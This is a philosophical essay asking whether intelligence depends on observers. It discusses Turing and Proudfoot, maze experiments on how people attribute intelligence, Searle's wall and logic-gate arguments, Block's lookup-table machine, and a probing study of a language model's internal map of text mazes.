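x is intelligent if and only if x appears intelligent to normal observers in normal conditions.

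This formula means very little until someone specifies the observers and the conditions. If "normal" just means that the observer judges correctly, the formula holds for mass too. Proudfoot takes her specification from the imitation game.

### The average interrogator

In the best-known version of the game, the Turing test of 1950, an interrogator questions a computer and a person, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Turing first described a similar game in which a man tries to pass for a woman. The computer does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as he would be in that game.

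Proudfoot takes the imitation game to be about the interrogator's response, whereas most commentators have taken it as a test of the machine's behaviour. She thinks it would be a strange way to test behaviour, since a tester could simply give the computer a set of problems, without a second contestant or any deception. The score also depends on the interrogator's mistakes, so a gullible interrogator or a lucky programmer could easily distort it. She derives from this the criterion that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, an average interrogator finds it intelligent in an unrestricted imitation game.

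Each part of the criterion has a purpose:

- It says "if" and not "if and only if", because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail.
- The interrogator is average, which means that he is no expert on machines. Turing made this a condition in a radio discussion in 1952.
- The game is unrestricted, so the conversation can turn to almost anything. This makes it much harder for a computer than the chess version.
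- The words "in the actual world" exclude a machine that finds all its replies in an enormous table. Turing discussed such a machine with his colleague Max Newman, who said that a computer would need thousands of millions of years to analyse every variation of a chess game.

The last condition fits badly with the comparison to colour. If the enormous table existed, an average interrogator would find the machine using it intelligent, and Proudfoot adds the condition to exclude such "merely logically possible counterexamples". But the machine is a counterexample only if it isn't intelligent. Nobody would deny that a paint was red if it looked red to all normal observers in all normal conditions. If the machine isn't intelligent, intelligence must depend on how a machine produces its replies as well as on how people react to them. Proudfoot can allow for this, since Turing said that the object's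 own properties also count, but her criterion doesn't specify those properties.

The choice of an average interrogator is also peculiar. Colour-blind people make poor judges of colour because they miss differences that others can see, but Turing's condition excludes people who know more, such as the man who has found out the rules.

Turing's condition can be defended. Proudfoot quotes his remark that anyone who sees "the cause and effect working themselves out in the brain" regards it as "unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. If knowing the mechanism were a reason to deny intelligence, a good enough neuroscientist could deny it to everybody. Turing's condition at least treats machines as people treat one another, since few of us know what is going on in our friends' brains. But the expert may simply be wrong to think that a mechanism rules out intelligence. An expert who avoided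 that mistake could judge as well as anyone else, and we wouldn't need to rely on the reactions of people who don't know how the machine works.

Proudfoot also concludes from her reading that Turing did not believe the mind is just a computer program. If the response of observers is part of what makes something a thinker, she argues, then no computational structure is enough for thinking by itself. The philosopher Michael Wheeler objected in a 2020 article that her interpretation assumes one particular version of response-dependence.

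Colour shows why it matters which version is right. Perhaps a surface is red partly because of how people would react to it. Or perhaps people's reactions only settle which property they call "red", and a surface with that property is red however anyone reacts. On the second view, a tomato could be red in a universe without eyes. If intelligence is like this, our reactions explain why we call some ways of working intelligent and not others. A machine that works in one of the ways we call intelligent would then be intelligent even if everyone found it dull, and its computational structure might be enough to make it intelligent after all.

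### Is the criterion subjective?

Several of Turing's readers have taken "emotional" to mean "subjective". Gualtiero Piccinini, for example, thought Turing meant that there is no objective way to apply the concept of intelligence. Proudfoot answers that judgments made by her criterion can be objective in the sense of being free from personal bias, but not in the sense of describing something independent of minds.

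She points to several features of the game that reduce bias. The interrogator cannot see the machine, so it doesn't lose marks for what Turing called an "inability to shine in beauty competitions". People also tend to see human qualities in machines. Turing wrote that playing against a paper machine gave him "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". The human contestant helps offset this tendency, because an interrogator inclined to see a mind behind every message will be generous to both contestants. Interrogators in early contests for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, were also very suspicious. They found it so embarrassing to mistake a machine for a human that they preferred to risk the opposite mistake.

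Bernardo Gonçalves makes a more practical objection, that an emotional concept is "mathematically empty" and would not bring anyone closer to building an intelligent machine. He argues that if only the interrogator's reaction counts, engineers should concentrate on deception, and "mechanical parrots" with a stock of ready-made answers will do well. Proudfoot replies that engineers need a way to recognize success, even if they can't learn from it how to succeed. They could also use the game to measure progress, comparing the machine first with a child and later with an adult. She sees no reason why a machine built only to deceive would do better than others.

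These replies make a good case that the game can be a fair test, but they don't show that the interrogator's reaction is part of intelligence, because a fair test can also measure something that exists independently of the test. A good thermometer is free from personal bias, but a room's temperature doesn't consist in its effect on thermometers. James Moor has interpreted the Turing test this way, as a source of evidence about a machine's inner processes. Proudfoot rejected his interpretation in her earlier article, arguing that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact for the evidence to be about. That follows only if she is already right about what Turing meant by "emotional".

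### Could society decide?

Shlomo Danziger goes further than Proudfoot and says that for Turing a machine is intelligent if human society perceives it as potentially intelligent. He thinks success in the imitation game would eventually cause people to see machines as intelligent, but doesn't itself make a machine intelligent.

Proudfoot finds this hard to reconcile with what Turing wrote. Turing called it "absurd" to answer whether machines can think with a Gallup poll. He also predicted that when a machine did something impressive, people would call its method "really rather base" and deny that it was thinking. Douglas Hofstadter later reacted similarly to the chess computer Deep Blue: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't". If Turing expected such reactions, he is unlikely to have hoped that the imitation game would persuade society that machines can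 think.

Danziger's view treats intelligence like money, as something that depends on what a society believes. A poll could record those beliefs, but many would come from people who have never used the machine in question. Proudfoot's view treats intelligence like colour. Her criterion depends on how an average person would respond after questioning the machine, so a whole society can be wrong about whether it is intelligent. However, someone still has to judge who counts as average.

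### Mice in a maze

Turing's claim that verdicts on intelligence depend on the judge's state of mind and training can be tested experimentally. In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016) showed people short animated films of a mouse looking for food in a maze, seen from above. The squares the mouse hadn't seen yet were dark, and the food was equally likely to be in any of them. After each film, viewers rated the mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5.

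The researchers wanted to know whether viewers judge the mouse's planning or its results. Suppose ten dark squares remain in two equally distant rooms, nine in the room on the left and one in the room on the right. A sensible mouse goes left. But if the food is on the right, a mouse that goes right will find it sooner. Viewers who judge by planning will think the mouse that went left is more intelligent, while those who judge by outcome may prefer the one that went right.

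To measure planning, the researchers compared each mouse with a computer planner. For every available move, the planner looks at all the squares where the food might be and divides the probability that it is there by the square of the distance. It adds these numbers up, along with a reduced value for the best moves that could follow. The total is the value Q of the move, and an ideal mouse always chooses the move with the highest value. A less reliable mouse chooses move i with probability:

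exp(Qᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Qⱼ/τ)

τ is the amount of noise in the mouse's decisions. Kryven (2018), in *Attributed Intelligence*, gives an example with four moves worth 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The mouse chooses the best move 96% of the time if τ is 0.1, but only 34% of the time if τ is 1. The researchers could also make a mouse forget where it had been, or tell it where to look so that it seemed to make a lucky guess. From the moves in a film, they could work out which settings had most probably produced them and rank the mouse's planning accordingly.

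Outcomes were easier to measure. The researchers counted how many moves the mouse made and how often it revisited a square.

In the first experiment, 12 people at the University of Waterloo each watched 30 films. They rated mice that planned well 4.7 on average when the mice were lucky and 4.6 when they were not. Mice that made a lucky guess averaged only 3.9, so these viewers seemed to care much more about planning than luck.

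The second experiment took place online, with 30 people in the final analysis and 40 films, about half of which stopped before the mouse found the food. This time, 19 people's ratings mostly followed the quality of the mouse's planning, while the others' followed the length of its search. When asked how they had decided, one viewer mentioned whether the mouse had checked "every nook and cranny" and another how long it had taken to find the treat. From these answers, two independent raters classified 19 people as judging by planning and 8 by outcome, but disagreed about the other three.

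| What the mouse did | Average rating by viewers who judged planning | Average rating by viewers who judged outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Planned well and was lucky | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Planned well and was unlucky | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Made a lucky guess | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Was forgetful and inefficient | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The two groups disagree about whether the unlucky planner is more intelligent than the lucky guesser. They were bound to differ somewhat, because Kryven and colleagues used the ratings to form the groups. But the viewers' explanations match the division well, and both groups rated the forgetful, inefficient mice clearly lowest.

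### Weaker planners and their verdicts

For her thesis, Kryven ran a larger study to find out why people judge differently. Its 94 participants first searched 12 mazes themselves, with a small bonus for using few steps. They then rated 28 films of searches by earlier human participants. According to their explanations, 55 judged by efficiency and 33 by outcome, while 6 gave mixed answers.

Kryven measured each person's planning ability by the share of their own steps that were optimal. The better people planned, the more their average rating of well-planned searches exceeded their average rating of badly planned ones, with a correlation of 0.54. Weaker planners were more likely to judge by outcome.

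The gap in ability was small, at least on these easy mazes. People who said they had thought about their own moves and judged others by efficiency took optimal steps 88% of the time, compared with 84% for those who said they had guessed and judged others by outcome. The two styles of judging also overlapped more than in the earlier experiment. When a film stopped early, even people who said they judged by outcome rated good decisions higher than poor ones, with averages of 3.35 and 2.98. Because everyone searched the mazes before rating the films, we can't tell from this study whether the practice changed their ratings.

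Kryven, Ullman and colleagues found in three experiments (*Plans or Outcomes*, 2021) that people used both planning and outcome as signs of intelligence. The weight they gave each correlated with their capacity for cognitive reflection, roughly the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind. The researchers suggest that people judge plans when they have enough information and mental resources, and otherwise rely on outcomes.

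This evidence supports Turing's remark up to a point. The same behaviour can seem more intelligent to one person than to another, partly because of the judge's own abilities. But it doesn't follow that the mouse's intelligence changes from one viewer to the next. In the 2016 online experiment, women gave ratings about 0.3 points higher than men, and older viewers about 0.24 points higher than younger ones, but few people would take these gaps as differences in the mice's intelligence.

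The thesis suggests a simpler explanation. To judge a plan, a viewer has to work out what a good plan would be. Viewers who find this difficult can judge by the result instead, and they have more reason to do so if the system they are judging plans better than they can. A quick success is reasonable evidence of good planning because good planners succeed sooner on average. If this is why the viewers disagree, those who judge by outcome are also assessing planning, but from indirect evidence. Kryven and colleagues also mention that some viewers may have credited the lucky mice with a hidden skill, such as a good sense of smell. Those viewers would disagree with the others about what the mouse could do, not about what intelligence is.

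A defender of response-dependence can say that people who plan poorly are unsuitable judges of intelligence, just as colour-blind people are unsuitable judges of a tomato's colour. An intelligent mouse is then one that appears intelligent to good planners. But in the maze their reactions seem to add nothing. A computer can rank the plans without reacting to them, and good planners rate a mouse highly because it plans well, not the other way round. Colour is a better candidate for response-dependence, because surfaces that reflect very different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same shade of red, and what those surfaces have in common is hard to state without mentioning how they look to us.

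The maze is a special case, however, because the researchers told viewers in advance what the mouse wanted and chose to treat efficient planning as a stand-in for intelligence. Their experiments therefore can't show that intelligence is independent of human reactions either. They also don't explain why people call efficient planning intelligent.

### Spiders, squirrels and surprise

The archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam write in *What is intelligent life?*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Aeon, that intelligence "exists only relative to our expectations". They regard it as a label that people attach to a jumble of separate traits, such as planning, tool use and communication, because these traits helped our ancestors to survive. Recognising someone who knew how to deal with a leopard was almost as useful as knowing how to do it oneself.

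According to Desmond and Haslam, surprise alerts us to intelligence. We see it when somebody achieves something we didn't think possible, as when an octopus named Otto put out the bright lights near his aquarium by squirting water at them. Once we understand how an animal or machine does something, we stop being surprised and stop calling it intelligent. They cite the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that intelligence is "whatever machines haven't done yet".

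Turing also thought that people see less intelligence in what they can predict, but he distinguished surprises that reveal something about the machine from those that reveal something only about the observer. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not "originate anything". Proudfoot reports Turing's reply that machines often took him by surprise, though he admitted that this was sometimes because he had done his calculations too hastily. He was more impressed when a machine that could learn did something interesting that nobody had taught it, as a teacher might be by a pupil.

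The mice are a problem for the surprise theory too. Viewers who judged by planning gave their best ratings to mice that went where a sensible searcher would go, and their worst to mice that blundered about. The lucky guessers do fit the theory, since their success was unexpected and some viewers gave them 4.9. But the high ratings for the planners suggest that predicting a system needn't make it seem less intelligent. It depends on how we predict it. A viewer who thinks "I would look in the big room first" predicts the mouse by assuming that it is sensible, which is Dennett's intentional stance, whereas Turing's second man predicts the system from the rules he has found out.

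Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which appears only to someone who has the sun behind them and looks at water droplets from the right angle. The rainbow is a good example of something that depends on a point of view, since where it appears is relative to the viewer's position, much as a train's speed is relative to a frame of reference. But its appearance doesn't require a reaction, because a camera in the same place would photograph it without expecting or feeling anything. The number of colours people see in it is more like a reaction.

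Desmond and Haslam's best animal example also counts against their conclusion. *Portia*, a kind of jumping spider, can plan a complicated route to its prey and follow it even after losing sight of the prey. Most people don't expect this of a spider, but Desmond and Haslam concede that our surprise "doesn't change what those spiders had been doing this whole time". They say much the same about machines, whose abilities don't change when people stop calling them intelligent. They also describe some attributions of intelligence as "false positives", which implies that there is a fact about whether something is intelligent and that these attributions get it wrong.

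A label can vary with people's expectations and still describe something real. Whether a suitcase is "too heavy" depends on the airline's limit, but it also depends on the suitcase's weight. Similarly, the spider can plan a detour whether or not anybody expects it to.

Even the shifting verdicts on chess computers may have less to do with surprise than Desmond and Haslam think. They point out that abilities such as language, planning and counting tend to come together in humans, unlike in other animals. Chess skill may likewise have seemed a good sign of general intelligence because the only good players were people, who could do many other things as well. Then people built computers that could play chess and do nothing else. Someone who stops treating chess as a sign of intelligence may just have learned that it is weak evidence of the other abilities, without changing their mind about what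 intelligence is.

Weight is an imperfect comparison, though, because it has a single scale. Desmond and Haslam argue more convincingly that intelligence is several things, which people combine because they go together in humans, but a sea otter that uses tools may not be able to count. A decathlon is a closer comparison. Officials chose the ten events and decided how many points an extra metre with the discus is worth, and a different points table might reverse the order of two athletes, but the officials' reactions don't affect how far the discus flies. Similarly, there can be facts about how well a spider plans and how well a sea otter uses tools, but which animal is more intelligent may have no answer until someone decides which abilities count and by how much.

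## Can facts inside a system settle whether it is intelligent?

A jumping spider plans a detour in its nervous system, where someone watching the spider cannot see the planning. An observer may therefore learn more about whether a system is intelligent from how it works than from what it does.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block both argued that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent. Searle thought that people are intelligent because of conscious processes in their brains, and that a computer has no such processes however well it performs. He concluded that a machine is intelligent only in relation to the people who use and interpret it. Block argued that two systems could behave alike in every situation when only one was intelligent, so even a perfect judge of behaviour could be wrong.

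### Searle's two senses of intelligence

*John Searle on Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) summarises a talk at Google in which Searle distinguished two senses of "intelligence". A machine can be intelligent in an observer-relative sense if it turns input into output by following rules for handling symbols. Humans and the higher animals are intelligent in an observer-independent sense, which involves perception, sensation and conscious experience.

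In *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a 2014 book review, Searle compared himself with his pocket calculator adding 2 and 2. He computes the answer whatever anybody thinks of him, while the calculator goes through electrical changes that count as addition only because people interpret them that way. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes this passage and dismisses it as something like a semantic quibble, on the grounds that if a computer could argue with us about whether it was intelligent, it would hardly matter what we called it.

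It mattered to Searle, who wrote in the same review that superintelligent computers would have, "literally speaking, no intelligence". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that such machines are dangerous because of how they behave, whether or not they are conscious. But Searle had granted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying planes and winning at chess. Hibbard is worried about observer-relative intelligence, which Searle never denied that machines could have.

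Searle therefore doesn't support the view that all intelligence is observer-relative. He says only that machine intelligence is, and he contrasts machines with people. One reader of the 2016 summary asked how consciousness could be observer-independent when it needs at least one observer, the conscious person. Searle's answer is in *The Construction of Social Reality*. A pain exists only if somebody feels it, but if Searle has a pain in his lower back, that is a fact whatever attitude anyone, including Searle, takes to it.

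Searle also did not think that only living things could be intelligent in the full sense. An artificial heart pumps blood although it contains no muscle, but a computer model of a heart does not pump blood. An artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate the brain's power to cause consciousness, and nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry this requires. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a heart does. For example, it may not skip a beat in terror or grow stronger with exercise.

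Someone therefore has to decide which of an organ's powers an artificial version must have. For the brain, Searle chooses consciousness. If McCarthy is right about intelligence, the relevant power is the ability to achieve goals. The difference between a model and the real thing is then much less clear, because a computer model of a person doing long division gets the right answer, whereas a model of a heart pumps no blood.

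### A wall that runs WordStar

In his lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle explains why he thinks a machine's computing depends on observers. He reprinted the lecture almost word for word in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

Searle starts from Turing's definition of a computing machine, which reads and rewrites 0s and 1s according to a set of rules. There are no digits physically inside a computer. Engineers treat one voltage as 0 and another as 1, and they could use something else instead. Block had described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested a group of trained pigeons. Searle thought this should have worried them more. Nobody can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. But if a computer only needs parts to which people can assign 0s and 1s,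 it can be made from almost anything.

Searle gave the example of the wall behind him. Its molecules are always moving, and he thought some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. By this reasoning, the wall was running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running every other program too.

The chess program in the locked office shows how such a reading could work. Suppose the program passes through a million states during a game. A wall in the same office passes through a million different states over the same period, if someone divides the time finely enough. An observer can then write a dictionary that pairs the wall's first state with the program's first, the second with the second, and so on. According to this dictionary, the wall has played the whole game.

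If a system runs a program whenever someone can map its physical states onto the program's states, then a wall can play chess as well as a computer does. What any machine computes would depend on the mapping someone chose, and so would its intelligence, if intelligence consists in what a machine computes.

### What a wall cannot do

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a similar argument in 1988, claiming that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) rejects this in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* He had already proposed a stricter condition in *On implementing a computation* (Chalmers, 1994), that a system runs a program only if its causal structure mirrors the program's formal structure.

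This condition covers what the system would do as well as what it does. *Computation implementation cognition* explains that on Chalmers's account, state changes must be reliable, and the system must mirror every change the program allows. Putnam's rock mirrors only one run. White has twenty possible first moves in chess, and the program has a reply to each. The observer's dictionary covers only the move that White made. If White had opened differently, the wall's molecules would have gone on much as before, and the dictionary would have been useless.

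Endicott (1996) makes a related point against Searle's wall example in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, recommending that we consider a physical system whose parts are disposed to act on one another over time, not a momentary slice of a wall. He also passes on a referee's suggestion that a system can have states that match a program without running it. A system runs a program only if the part that stores it interacts causally with the rest. An engineer who alters the chess computer's stored scoring rule will change its moves, but no part of the wall stores a scoring rule.

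In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program does on a given input, and concludes that a program can never explain feelings or visual experiences. Perhaps it is odd to suppose that moves a computer never made could affect what it feels during a game, if it feels anything. But being able to play chess includes being able to answer moves that the opponent didn't make. A film of a grandmaster's game shows the right moves in order, and nobody can play against it. Whatever Bishop's argument shows about consciousness, it doesn't show that the wall is intelligent.

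### Zeros, ones and voltages

Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation that included causal relations between states would probably exclude the wall. He thought this made no difference to his deeper argument, which is about syntax, the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them. He said that syntax is not a physical feature like mass. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would function as chairs only if somebody used them or thought of them as chairs. In the same way, he argued, a pattern of events in a brain or a machine is computation only if somebody gives it that role.

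This argument is also different from the Chinese room, Searle's best-known thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses an English rule book to answer written questions in Chinese. His answers are good, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle inferred that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding them. In the later argument, he says that physics alone does not even make something a symbol. He was more cautious in The New York Review of Books, where he said only that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically digital computers, and that somebody might still succeed.

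A logic gate illustrates what he had in mind. This one has two input wires and one output wire, and each can have a low or a high voltage:

| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| low | high | low | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| high | low | low | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
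| high | high | high | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

If high voltage means 1, the circuit's output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If low voltage means 1, the same circuit's output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Nothing in the circuit makes one reading more correct than the other.

John Preston agrees with Searle that computing is not an intrinsic property of machines, but thinks Searle draws the wrong conclusion from this. In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Preston argues that what a computer computes depends on a designer having assigned 0 and 1 to particular voltages at some time in the past, not on anyone observing it or on anybody's present opinion. The designer either did this or didn't, so there is an objective answer to what the machine is computing. Preston compares this to currency, which depends on what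 a central bank once did. Computing is still not intrinsic, in his view, because it depends on someone having labelled the machine's states, unlike the properties that physicists and chemists study.

However, the circuit limits what the labels can make it compute. An "exclusive or" gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, so two rows of its table end in 1 and two in 0. In the gate above, three rows end in the same voltage and the fourth doesn't. No choice of labels can change that, so no interpretation can make it an "exclusive or" gate. Endicott adds that there is good evidence for an interpretation of a whole system if treating certain states as symbols makes sense of what the system does, and continues to do so as the system deals with its surroundings.

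Biology also poses a problem for Searle. *John Searle on Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* is sympathetic to him but finds this the weakest point of his case, because DNA seems to involve information processing that evolved without anyone to interpret it. Cells were building proteins from DNA sequences long before biologists assigned letters to DNA's parts. Searle could say that this was just chemistry until biologists interpreted it, but then it's unclear what the cells lacked that information processing requires.

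Even if Searle is right that syntax is observer-relative, the intelligence of machines is observer-relative only if it consists in their syntax. McCarthy's definition is open to this objection because it calls intelligence the *computational* part of the ability to achieve goals. A defender can drop "computational" and define intelligence as the part of that ability that depends on how a system's internal states guide what it does. Suppose an engineer relabels every gate in a self-driving car, so that each 0 becomes a 1 and each 1 a 0. The engineer's diagrams will look different, but the car will still stop for a pedestrian. Stopping is a physical effect, like a carburettor's mixing of air and fuel, and Searle accepts that physical effects don't depend on anyone's interpretation. He could still object that people make stopping the car's purpose, but that objection is about goals, and his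 argument about syntax doesn't support it.

### The machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike, and be disposed to behave alike in every possible situation, yet differ in intelligence.

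To show this, he imagined a machine for passing the Turing test. Its programmers have a long time and a great deal of patience, and they write down every conversation of a certain length in which one party always responds sensibly. The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a remark.
2. The machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark, and types the reply that comes next in it.
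3. The judge types another remark.
4. The machine finds a conversation that begins with everything the two of them have typed so far, and again types what comes next.

Block's machine always responds sensibly, because its programmers have listed a sensible reply to anything a judge might say. Even surprising questions are on the list, so a judge who goes by the machine's behaviour will be satisfied. Block nevertheless says that the machine isn't intelligent at all, because the intelligence in its replies is the programmers' and the machine only searches a list.

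Chalmers's condition excludes the wall but not this machine, because the machine would also have replied sensibly to any other remark. The two programs for noughts and crosses behaved differently once someone reversed the rules, but Block's list already includes conversations in which someone changes the rules of a game. Behaviour therefore can't reveal the difference between his machine and an intelligent speaker, at least until the conversation runs longer than the programmers prepared for.

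The list would be absurdly long. If a conversation has 20 turns, and each turn has a million sensible continuations, the number of entries is:

(10⁶)²⁰ = 10¹²⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10⁴⁰ of the conversations on the machine's list. Some critics object that an impossible machine proves little. In the real world, anything that converses sensibly about everything can't be using such a list, so its conversation is excellent evidence of intelligence.

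Block could accept that passing the Turing test is excellent evidence of intelligence. He answers that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a theory of what intelligence *is*. If being intelligent meant being disposed to reply sensibly, anything with that disposition would be intelligent, however unrealistic it was. Similarly, a definition of "triangle" that also applied to some squares would be wrong even if nobody ever drew one of those squares. So the size of the list helps defend the Turing test as a way to detect intelligence, but not as a definition of it. The list's size may also explain why it seems unintelligent to us, since a speaker with a brain of ordinary size has to produce sensible replies with far less storage. Choi's 2026 measure takes this into account by penalising lookup tables for their length.

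Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but for a different reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its internal processes. He compares the machine to a man who woos a woman with romantic poetry that somebody else is whispering to him. The comparison describes the machine well, but it seems to concede most of Block's point. The woman hears the same words whether the man composes them or repeats them, so she can't tell which he is doing unless she knows where the words come from.

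Block also thought that descriptions of behaviour often include more than an observer can see. In a passage reproduced in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he says that the movements someone makes in throwing something might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get rid of ants. He also warns against defining intelligence as a disposition to give "sensible" responses, because "sensible" is itself a mental notion, closely related to "intelligent". The programmers need that notion to write their list, and a judge needs some standard to call a reply sensible. Block's example therefore keeps the evaluator in the Turing test, but shows that even one with a perfect standard for replies may misjudge whether the speaker is intelligent.

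He argues that some processes, such as looking up every reply, don't amount to intelligence, but he doesn't establish which ones do. Many cases fall between his machine and a person who works everything out. Most strong chess programs have at some time used a book of stored openings, and grandmasters also memorise openings. It would be strange to call them unintelligent while they play stored or memorised moves and intelligent once they start calculating. Someone has to decide how much looking up is too much, or accept that it is a matter of degree.

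Block and Searle are on the same side, but their arguments also conflict. Searle holds that information processing in a machine depends on somebody's interpretation. If he is right, Block cannot claim as a fact that his machine only looks up its replies in a list, and his argument needs that fact. Block can answer with the causal account of computation. Corrupting one entry in the list will spoil one reply in one conversation, whereas damaging a chess program's scoring rule will spoil its play in thousands of positions that are new to it. Engineers can do these experiments without agreeing on which voltage is a 1.

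### A language model in a maze

Nobody has built Block's machine, but researchers can look inside real systems for something better than a list. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model a text maze, with one character for each square, and asked it to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right. The model could see the whole maze. The 300 mazes measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from no inner walls to a dense network of them. The researchers ran the model ten times on each maze.

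Arghal and colleagues first looked at the model's behaviour. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. When they rotated a maze, reflected it, or swapped the starting point and the goal, its performance didn't change significantly. In another set of mazes, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. They suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

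The researchers then examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it reads a maze. They trained a probe, a much smaller neural network, to predict what was on a square from its coordinates and some of these activations. The possible labels were agent, goal, wall, open, and padding, which stood for squares outside the smaller mazes. The researchers combined the probe's predictions for every square into what they call the model's cognitive map.

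The probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 mazes. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was right only 39.1% of the time on mazes of that size. The better probe found between 83% and 99% of the goal squares, depending on maze size, but its maps were blurred, with the goal also marked on several neighbouring squares. When it had to pick a single square for the goal, it was off by less than two steps on average.

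The most interesting test brought the two kinds of evidence together. A move can be wrong in the real maze and still be sensible for an agent that is mistaken about where things are. Arghal and colleagues therefore checked the model's moves against the decoded map as well as against the maze:

| Size of maze | Best moves in the real maze | Best moves on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
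|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of the moves were the best available on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

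These figures need careful interpretation. In an open maze with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are equally good, so a wrong move can easily suit a slightly different map by chance. The moves also fit the real maze better than they fit the decoded map, at every maze size. If the map accurately showed what the model believes, one would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to picking a single square for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidates, the moves fit the map better than they fit the maze. But having more candidates also gives a move more chances to count as right.

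They trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the maze and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for a random guess. It predicted five moves in a row only 7.3% of the time, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, because paths through a maze often continue in the same direction and anyone who knows this will beat it. Even so, the probe's large improvement after the model reasoned is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing inside the model corresponds to a plan.

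### Who decides what a decoded state represents?

A probe, like the observer's dictionary for the wall, translates the physical states of a system into terms that an observer has chosen. Arghal and colleagues picked the five labels and used the real mazes to teach the probe when each was correct. The probe could not have identified a square as dangerous or as containing a key, because it had no label for either. Searle would regard the cognitive map as one more interpretation from outside. He says in The New York Review of Books that the information in computers and temperature gauges is derivative and depends on conscious minds.

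But the probe can fail in a way that the dictionary can't, because its makers don't see the answers first. Arghal and colleagues kept 300 runs out of the training for their probe that predicted moves, then tested it on those runs. The dictionary for the wall would be worthless in a test like that. So although the researchers choose the labels, how well the labels fit depends on the model. Probes can fail even on small networks, as Rajcic and Søgaard found when theirs could not be used to tell what the networks had learned.

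A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the goal square, but the model may not use that information, just as a tree's rings contain information about rainfall in past centuries that the tree doesn't use. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself. This is a real possibility here because the simpler probe did so much worse.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Arghal and colleagues gave the model one maze and replaced some of its activations with those from a second maze, with the agent or goal in a different place. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the positions where the model processes the maze or just before it outputs its move. Changing a single layer at the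 kind of position where their probes had decoded the map had no effect. They describe these experiments as preliminary and say they have not yet established the causal link between the map and the moves.

Even if later experiments showed that moving the "goal" in the model's activations reliably sent the model to a different square, "goal" would still be the researchers' label. A model instructed to avoid that square would also need to represent its location, and a probe might find that representation just as easily. To tell the two models apart, researchers would need to see whether each one uses the information to approach the square or to avoid it, which requires looking at its moves as well as its activations.

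Looking inside the mouse would tell researchers more than watching it, which leaves open that it might be a skilled cheese-lover or a bungling cheese-hater. If they could find where the mouse represents the cheese, and which movements it represents as bringing it closer to the cheese, they could check whether it chooses those movements for that reason or despite it. They would still be interpreting the mouse, but with much less freedom.

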